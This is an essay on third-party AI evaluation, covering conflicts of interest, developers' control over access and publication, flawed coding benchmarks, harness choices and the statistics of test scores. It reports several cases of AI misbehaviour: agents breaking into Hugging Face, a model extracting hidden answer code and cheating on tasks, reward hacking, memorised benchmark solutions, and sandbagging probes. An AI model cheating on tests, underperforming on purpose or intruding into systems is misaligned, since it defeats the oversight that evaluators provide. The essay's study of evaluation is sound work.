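# Can AI developers rate their evaluators? Feedback on third-party AI evaluation and the conflicts of interest in it

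## How AI developers and their outside evaluators depend on each other

Third-party AI evaluation is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it (the developer), by an outside organisation (the evaluator). The evaluator's conclusion is called its verdict. Evaluators try to find out whether a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether its developer's safeguards work. Some of this work is careful and some is rushed, and often only the developer saw enough of it to tell which. Developers and evaluators already need a great deal from each other, and whether developers should have a say in rating their evaluators depends partly on what those needs are.

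### Evaluators and their work

Third-party AI evaluation is a small field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimated that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which specialises in biology, are nonprofits. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Commercial firms also evaluate models, including Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Governments do so mainly through the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One developer may use several kinds of evaluator. OpenAI, for example, listed the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as outside testers when it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute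 (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

Evaluators test a model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses to see what it can do or whether it misbehaves. The result holds for that model under those conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the settings tested.

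An audit starts from the developer's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, are among the paper's co-authors, so it partly reflects evaluators' own view of what their profession should become. An evaluator can do some of an audit without running a model. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of a risk report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discussed the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that a survey on the use of the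 model had problems of sample size and framing, and so gave little evidence about the overall risk.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that developers do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. If she is right, evaluators are also harder to rate. A company that disputes its financial auditor's work can cite an accounting standard, but an AI developer that thinks its evaluator used the wrong method often has only its own opinion against the evaluator's.

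An embedded evaluator has staff working inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. The case for this arrangement grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. According to Apollo, much of the risk comes from models that the developer uses internally, and it depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion,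 but its point about timing holds regardless.

### What the evaluator needs

An evaluator may depend on the developer to select it, pay it, give it access and let it publish. Selection comes first because outsiders can't examine an unreleased model without an invitation. Reuters reported in October 2026 that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers.

Payment arrangements vary more. According to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credit for using its models. The compensation never depends on the result, and some assessors decline it. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the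 use of a model. METR has disclosed, according to NPR, that free use of the models and its work with unreleased ones give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

What an evaluator can find out depends on the access a developer gives it. Without special permission, it can study only the products that any customer can buy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside developers. This access included the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out while working toward an answer.

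An evaluator may also need the developer's approval to publish its findings. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors had to submit their work for written approval before publishing it, and the outputs of unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Brundage and colleagues say that such contracts are tailored to each case and their terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that relies on non-public information.

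AI developers probably have most of the bargaining power over outside evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", but they would not invite evaluators in, or negotiate terms with them, if they got nothing in return.

### What the developer needs

A developer cannot convincingly vouch for itself, and it cannot publish everything others would need to check its claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for working with outsiders. It says some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who then share evidence and conclusions with the public. Working with outside evaluators can also improve a developer's public ratings. In the Future of Life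 Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly for its "diverse engagement with external testing".

The developer also wants findings it can use. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside assessors could not easily repeat such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise the method instead. Over several weeks, they received details of the procedure and results and sent back recommendations. OpenAI reports that some of these recommendations changed the final procedure.

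Evaluators who are given deep access to a developer's systems have to keep much of what they learn secret. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed even within the organisation. Developers have reason to worry about leaks. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had systematically probed its infrastructure in May. The probing included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information, and called both incidents near-misses.

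Developers want speed as well, because a late evaluation can hold up a release. NPR found in SecureBio's own disclosure that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Speed here helps the developer but hurts the quality of the evaluation, so a developer that praised its evaluator for promptness might be praising it for doing less.

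### The arrangements of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Late that month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their companies' safety practices. That promise is voluntary, and NPR noted at the time that no law required such evaluations.

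Anthropic announced its scheme on 15 October. It has three tiers, according to Reuters. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require them to remove confidential information, and they may challenge those removals in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish. Six METR employees have this access. They use company hardware and office space and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues,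 according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent examiners in large banks, a comparison that is generous to Anthropic because banks do not choose their examiners.

The scheme produced its first result within three weeks, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The report assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR told readers about these redactions, as it had the right to do.

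OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the terms at length in the newsletter thezvi, describes their tasks as follows.

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It is to check whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice, by testing four specific claims, for example that training did not reward such behaviour.
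- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model is rewarded for success. A second assessment, of the systems that monitor models, still depends on agreement about its scope.
- Transluce is to examine the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI itself uses to check how its models behave after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks that this looks a lot like contract work.

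Critics said the plan fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce concedes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access in its own six-week pilot is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz observed on 28 November that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

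### Why the developer's opinion is worth having, and why it is suspect

The developer knows things about its system that an outsider with a few days or weeks will miss. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports, for example, that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, two of them from METR, had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, takes this as a reason to discount the study. It is at least as good a reason to ask the engineers who built the system what the investigators got wrong, since those engineers can recognise a misread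 log or a misunderstood tool. Anthropic implicitly acknowledges that outsiders know less when it says that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands.

A developer also gains from a lenient evaluation. A mild verdict helps it release on time and reassures customers, while a harsh one may be used against it in court. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, though they gave the protection of trade secrets as their reason and Anthropic later became more open in negotiations. So when a developer calls an evaluation sloppy,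 it may be reporting a real flaw or resenting the verdict, and the complaint can read the same in both cases.

### How developers already judge their evaluators

AI developers often judge their evaluators informally, but they rarely give formal ratings, in which they answer set questions about an evaluator's work and someone compiles the answers.

Developers' most routine feedback to evaluators is comments on drafts. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. This is hard when a company uses the same review to approve publication. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI checked drafts for accuracy and also decided whether the evaluator could publish, so an evaluator who received a "correction" had to consider that refusing it might jeopardize publication.

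Developers also reply to evaluators in public, which lets outsiders see what the developer thinks the evaluator got wrong and weigh its reasons. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss when it recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is about as close as current practice comes to a developer rating its evaluators and explaining the rating.

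Complaints are mostly private. In the Transluce pilot, an evaluator that disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions can go to a contact at the company, then to its executives, and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A developer unhappy with its evaluator's competence has no obvious outside body to turn to, and would presumably complain to the evaluator itself.

A developer's most important judgement of an evaluator is probably whether to work with it again, and on what terms. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Developers need not explain these decisions, so if an evaluator gets no second contract, outsiders cannot tell whether it did poor work or reached an unwelcome verdict.

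## What a developer can judge: methods, consistency and cost

A developer that drops an evaluator for poor work should be able to say what was poor about it. The evaluator may have used a bad method, treated one company more harshly than another, or taken too long and charged too much. Developers have good evidence about methods because they can compare a test with their own records of the same model. They know much less about an evaluator's consistency, which depends partly on what it does at other companies, and they mostly see only their own costs.

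### What the developer can see of a method

When an outsider tests a model, the developer often has records the outsider lacks, such as the model's full reasoning, the developer's own results on similar tests, and the settings it trained the model to work in. Its engineers may therefore notice that a tool crashed halfway through a task or that an automatic grader rejected a correct answer.

Developers may never see a test's questions, though. Keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model scores too high because the questions were in its training data, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. (The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.) So a developer's complaint about a private test may rest on the few questions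 it could reconstruct from its logs.

Public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, don't have this problem. Anyone can read the tasks and check a complaint about them. Outside evaluators also reuse public benchmarks, so an error in one can affect many evaluations.

### Flawed tasks in two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code containing it, then writes a fix. The model passes if its fix satisfies tests that it cannot see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from an older benchmark whose tests were unreliable. Three software experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

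That review missed many flawed problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a re-examination of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and another team re-checked whatever they flagged. They concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

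In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not specify. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For one of these problems, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once. The tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. A further 5.1% had various other defects.

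The 59.4% figure is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI examined, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. Nobody gave the other 362, which o3 could solve reliably, the same scrutiny. Because OpenAI started from failures, it was bound to find mostly errors that had lowered scores. It would have found few tests that accept bad solutions, since models tend to pass problems with such tests.

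OpenAI did look separately for one error that raises scores, which is memorisation. It had GPT-5 question three other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI says it became suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. So OpenAI was criticising both a benchmark it had curated and scores it had benefited from. However, it had less to lose by doing so because it was giving up a benchmark on which the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

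OpenAI told other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited that benchmark too and retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time an automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

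The 445 unflagged tasks did not get this review, so that estimate leaves out any problems the filter missed. But the search was less one-sided than the earlier one, because reviewers also looked for tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. The engineers found that lax tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found this in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

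The scores suggest that some bad solutions passed, as well as some good ones failing. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed a fair number of broken ones. Some of those passes may have been good solutions, and others were presumably incomplete fixes that got through lax tests.

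Artificial Analysis, an outside organisation that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit because of a different error that inflated models' scores, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It had found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code, instead of solving the tasks.

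### OpenAI's criteria for a good evaluation

Benchmark audits deal with existing tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) goes further and describes what a good outside evaluation should contain. The playbook could easily be made into a rating form, though OpenAI did not present it as one.

Much of it concerns the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and retry rules. A model may finish a long task in a harness that remembers earlier steps and retries failed ones, and never finish it in a simpler harness. The right harness therefore depends on the claim that the evaluator wants to support:

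- To find out what a model is capable of, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user might plausibly build. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation.
- To compare models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance.
- To test safeguards, the evaluator should build the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount. Too small a budget misses attacks that would work, and too large a budget exaggerates how likely they are.

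A model's token budget can affect its score as much as the harness does. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on simulated computer networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved a model's performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that in such a case the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

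The rest of the playbook covers hazards that can distort a score. A model can score too high because it found a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task (reward hacking) or had seen the answers before. It can score too low because it refused to answer, the task was impossible, or it recognised the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). OpenAI wants evaluators to check samples for these hazards in every assessment and to report how any confirmed cases changed the result.

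Two of its examples come from evaluators' own reports. METR first measured GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours on its scale of task length, then found reward hacking among the successes and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when it had information that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the good behaviour less reassuring.

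A third party could check most of these criteria by seeing whether an evaluator's report states the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. Deciding whether the evaluator tried hard enough to draw out a capability takes much more judgement, and the developer knows the most about it. OpenAI shares guidance on elicitation with its evaluators and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This help is useful, but it makes it harder to assign fault. If an evaluator follows the developer's setup guide and the test goes wrong, the evaluator may get a bad rating for method because of the developer's mistake. A rating form would need to record who supplied each part of the setup and who had agreed to check it.

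OpenAI's playbook leaves open how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, a question central to the work of evaluators such as Apollo. The advice it does give may gain some authority. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions the playbook as part of the groundwork for standards and announces that the company has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards into practical criteria for third-party assessors. A company that evaluators examine is therefore helping to define what counts as competent evaluation. OpenAI has plainly thought about these problems in detail, and its technical advice may be excellent, but other parties need a say in the criteria too.

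### One model, two scores

People can disagree over method without anyone having made an error. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which the company's staff found hard to reconcile with the model's success at other games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI built a harness that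 kept the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI recommended that people comparing models rely on evaluations with these settings, which its products use.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The best score was 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

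ARC Prize regards these as answers to separate questions. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's own playbook supports this distinction, since it recommends a shared harness for comparing models and the strongest available harness for finding out what one can do. OpenAI had a good point that the Standard harness understates what its customers can get from the model. But a complaint that ARC Prize used the wrong harness would be hard to assess unless the developer also said which claim the harness was wrong for.

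ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result separately on its leaderboard, but others were less careful. OpenAI said in its launch post that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, and many people compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Outsiders could work this out because ARC Prize had published both scores and its testing code, but they could not have checked the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries forward, which is hidden even from ARC Prize.

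### Looking for errors in one direction

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and its inquiry into ARC-AGI-3 both began with results that made its models look weak. People naturally look for mistakes when a number surprises them, but a developer that mainly checks unfavorable results can mislead even if every error it reports is real.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model truly solves 60. The grader rejects 10 of the correct solutions and accepts 10 incorrect ones, so the measured score is still 60. If the developer finds and reports only the wrong rejections, and the evaluator fixes them, the score rises to 70, which is 10 points too high even though each correction was justified.

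Whether an error hurts the developer depends on what the test is for. A high score on a coding benchmark helps to sell a model, but a high score on a test of hacking ability may mean extra safeguards or a delayed release, so the developer benefits from a low score. The same benchmark can serve both purposes. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified scores when it released models and also tracked them under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding how to handle severe risks. If an evaluator's weak harness lowered the score, the model would be harder to sell, but the developer could also avoid extra safeguards.

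OpenAI also points out errors that work in its favor, such as weak harnesses in tests of dangerous abilities. Its playbook reports OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.5 does better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness uses compaction, so a harness without it would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". It also cites with approval METR's downward correction for GPT-5.4, although lowering a score on a test of hazardous capability makes the model look safer.

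This counts against the crudest version of the worry, but a developer risks little by giving general advice. It would risk much more by telling an evaluator, in the week before a release, that a particular reassuring result was too low. Anyone who collects ratings should find out how often developers do this, and ask them to examine a random selection of passes and failures instead of the results that annoyed them.

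### Would the evaluator get the same result again?

Evaluators can be inconsistent in several ways. An evaluator may get a different result when it repeats a test, disagree with another evaluator about the same model, or treat some developers better than others. A developer can observe some repeat tests and can compare evaluators if it has hired more than one. It cannot tell by itself whether an evaluator treats developers equally, because it sees only its own case.

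Even repeat tests are easy to misjudge, because chance alone moves scores by more than most people expect. Suppose that a model passes 60% of tasks of a certain type, and an evaluator tests it twice, each time on a fresh set of 50 independent tasks. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 9.8 percentage points. Ninety-five percent of differences will fall within 1.96 times that, which is about 19 points in either direction. The model could score 52% in March and 70% in April without having changed and without anyone making a mistake. To narrow the range to 5 points, the evaluator would need about 740 tasks in each run, nearly fifteen times as many.

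Using the same 50 tasks both times helps because the two runs can't differ in difficulty. If the model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 10, and solves the other 20 half the time, its average is still 60%, but two runs will usually differ by no more than about 12 points. The evaluator learns how steady the model is on those 50 tasks, but not whether the tasks are typical.

When a developer calls an evaluator inconsistent after an 18-point swing, the swing may therefore be due to a small sample. To check this, a third party needs to know the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, and whether the two runs shared any tasks. The individual results would help even more.

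METR (2026) ran a harder check in January, when it enlarged the task suite behind its time-horizon measurements and moved the measurements to different software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR recalculated the figure for 14 models, and the new values generally lay within the old confidence intervals. This is mildly reassuring, but a new value can fall within a wide interval and still be quite far from the old one.

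Developers' own figures aren't always steadier than outside evaluators'. Fortune compared archived versions of the Astra launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication, TNW reports. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The score for Anthropic's competing model Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise. That is a fair point, and developers should make the same allowance when an outside evaluator's number differs slightly from theirs.

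### A scoring rule that moved a result from 11 hours to over 270

Besides chance, an evaluator's scoring choices can change a result. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such attempts, and it published the result of each choice.

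| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All of these figures come from the same model and the same attempts. Under the usual rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that METR finds most informative, so the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

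Counting a cheating attempt as a success overstates the model's skill, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but counting it as a failure understates that skill if the model could have done the task properly. OpenAI could reasonably argue about which rule to use, and could point out, as METR itself does, that the instructions and the harness influence how often a model cheats. It could not reasonably call METR inconsistent for producing several numbers, because METR reported the result under each rule and said which rule it normally uses.

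Publishing all the figures also makes it harder for anyone to choose the rule after seeing the result. A company would prefer 270 hours if it wanted to advertise its model, and 11.3 hours if it wanted to show that the model was too weak to be dangerous. METR based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. A third party could recheck the scoring from the transcripts, but it would also need OpenAI's figures to recheck the conclusion.

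Such disputes will probably become more frequent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Agreement between evaluators, and equal treatment

Two competent evaluators can disagree because they had different evidence. METR's October assessment of Anthropic found that the company was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, by Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's explanation, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that it had included data from models not yet released. The two figures are compatible, since 1.7 falls within METR's interval,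 but someone who saw only the numbers might still have marked one of the parties down for an error.

Anthropic's redactions would make it hard for an outsider to examine that case further. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations quite uncertain. If Anthropic disputed METR's reading of that material, the public could not tell who was right, and even a reviewer with full access might not be sure.

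Equal treatment is even harder for a developer to judge. Suppose an evaluator gives one company's model ten attempts at each task and a competitor's model three, or lets one company comment on two drafts and the other on none. Neither company would notice anything odd. Both might be satisfied with the evaluator, and their average rating would then be high.

Unequal treatment can also have innocent causes. METR recalculated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them. It left out the rest because some were no longer available, some needed major changes to the testing software, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may lead it to measure a model late or not at all. A developer whose model is waiting can't easily tell whether the cause is a full schedule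 or favouritism. Someone with access to the evaluator's files for several clients could compare budgets, attempts, scoring rules and dates, and repeat part of the work where the files looked suspicious.

Evaluators can treat developers equally even when they use different settings for different models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always keep the scoring of answers comparable, but allows the prompts and settings that produce the answers to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. ARC Prize's two harnesses are consistent with this, because actions are counted the same way on both and only the conditions of play change. A developer has a stronger case for special settings if its competitors can have them too.

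### What an evaluation costs, and who pays

"Cost" on a feedback form could mean the evaluator's fee, computing, staff time on both sides, or the delay to a release. If a developer answers with a single number, nobody else can see how it combined these.

Fees are the hardest to compare because most of the contracts are private. An evaluator that declines payment, as METR does, would look almost free to a developer, but donors have to cover the cost of its work.

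Computing costs are easier to judge, at least for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize gives the cost of every run of GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games. The runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and running all six levels of reasoning effort on both harnesses cost about $358,500 in total. Higher-scoring runs tended to cost less. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, and the most expensive run on the Standard harness was the one with reasoning turned off. So the cost depends a good deal on the harness and on how the model behaves in it, and the developer is responsible for some of that behaviour. ARC Prize also paid about 500 people to provide human baselines, at $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed. At one session each, that would be $57,500 before bonuses.

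Staff time is probably the largest cost of a deep evaluation. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a little over eleven weeks, according to Infobae. It reviewed data on training and computing and interviewed employees. Anthropic pays for those employees' time, which would not appear on any invoice from METR. Apollo planned to have six people work at OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months. Checking the tests also takes a lot of work. OpenAI's original review of SWE-bench problems took at least 5,097 judgements (three for each of 1,699 problems), and at least 82 of the 500 problems it kept were still flawed. The later audits needed at least 828 judgements for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro.

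Delay may matter more to a developer than all the rest, and it is also the easiest to blame on the wrong party. An evaluator that gets less time than agreed, as SecureBio did with Astra, might deliver late because the developer gave it access late. Both sides could settle most disputes about this by checking their email for the dates when the developer granted access, answered questions and returned comments.

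The developer knows how much staff time it spent, how much computing credit it gave the evaluator and how long the evaluation delayed its release. It usually doesn't know how long the evaluator spent preparing, how many tests it built and abandoned, or whether a donor paid the rest of the evaluator's costs. A third party could work out much of the total cost from invoices, usage logs and timesheets if both sides agreed to share them.

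### Why cheap evaluations can look better than they are

Good practice often makes an evaluation more expensive. More tasks narrow the margin of error, larger budgets reveal abilities that smaller ones miss, and people have to read transcripts to catch reward hacking. If developers rate evaluators on low cost, evaluators can most easily improve their ratings by doing less of this work. The temptation is stronger in tests of dangerous abilities, because a shallow test is also more likely to miss the ability and produce the reassuring result that the developer wants.

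Suppose one evaluator charges $10,000 to run 50 tasks and another charges $60,000 to run 500. If a model passes 60% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way for the first evaluator and about 4 for the second. The first also charges more per task, at $200 compared with $120. It would therefore rate better if developers were asked about total cost, but worse if they were asked about cost per task.

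Coverage needs a careful definition, or evaluators could pad their tests with easy or nearly identical tasks. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, but only about 510 are sound if OpenAI's estimate is right. For a test of capabilities, a sensible unit might be the valid task, reported with the number of attempts and the budget for each. For a test of safeguards, it might be the type of attack. An embedded evaluator might count the claims it examined, such as the four that Apollo is to test at OpenAI, but no single number can show that some claims take far more work than others.

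OpenAI suggests that evaluators report a similarly named measure, the expected cost per successful solve, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If a model breaks into a simulated network in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $40, a success costs $800 on average. This figure is valuable in a report because it indicates how affordable the attack would be for a criminal, but it doesn't measure whether the evaluator was good value.

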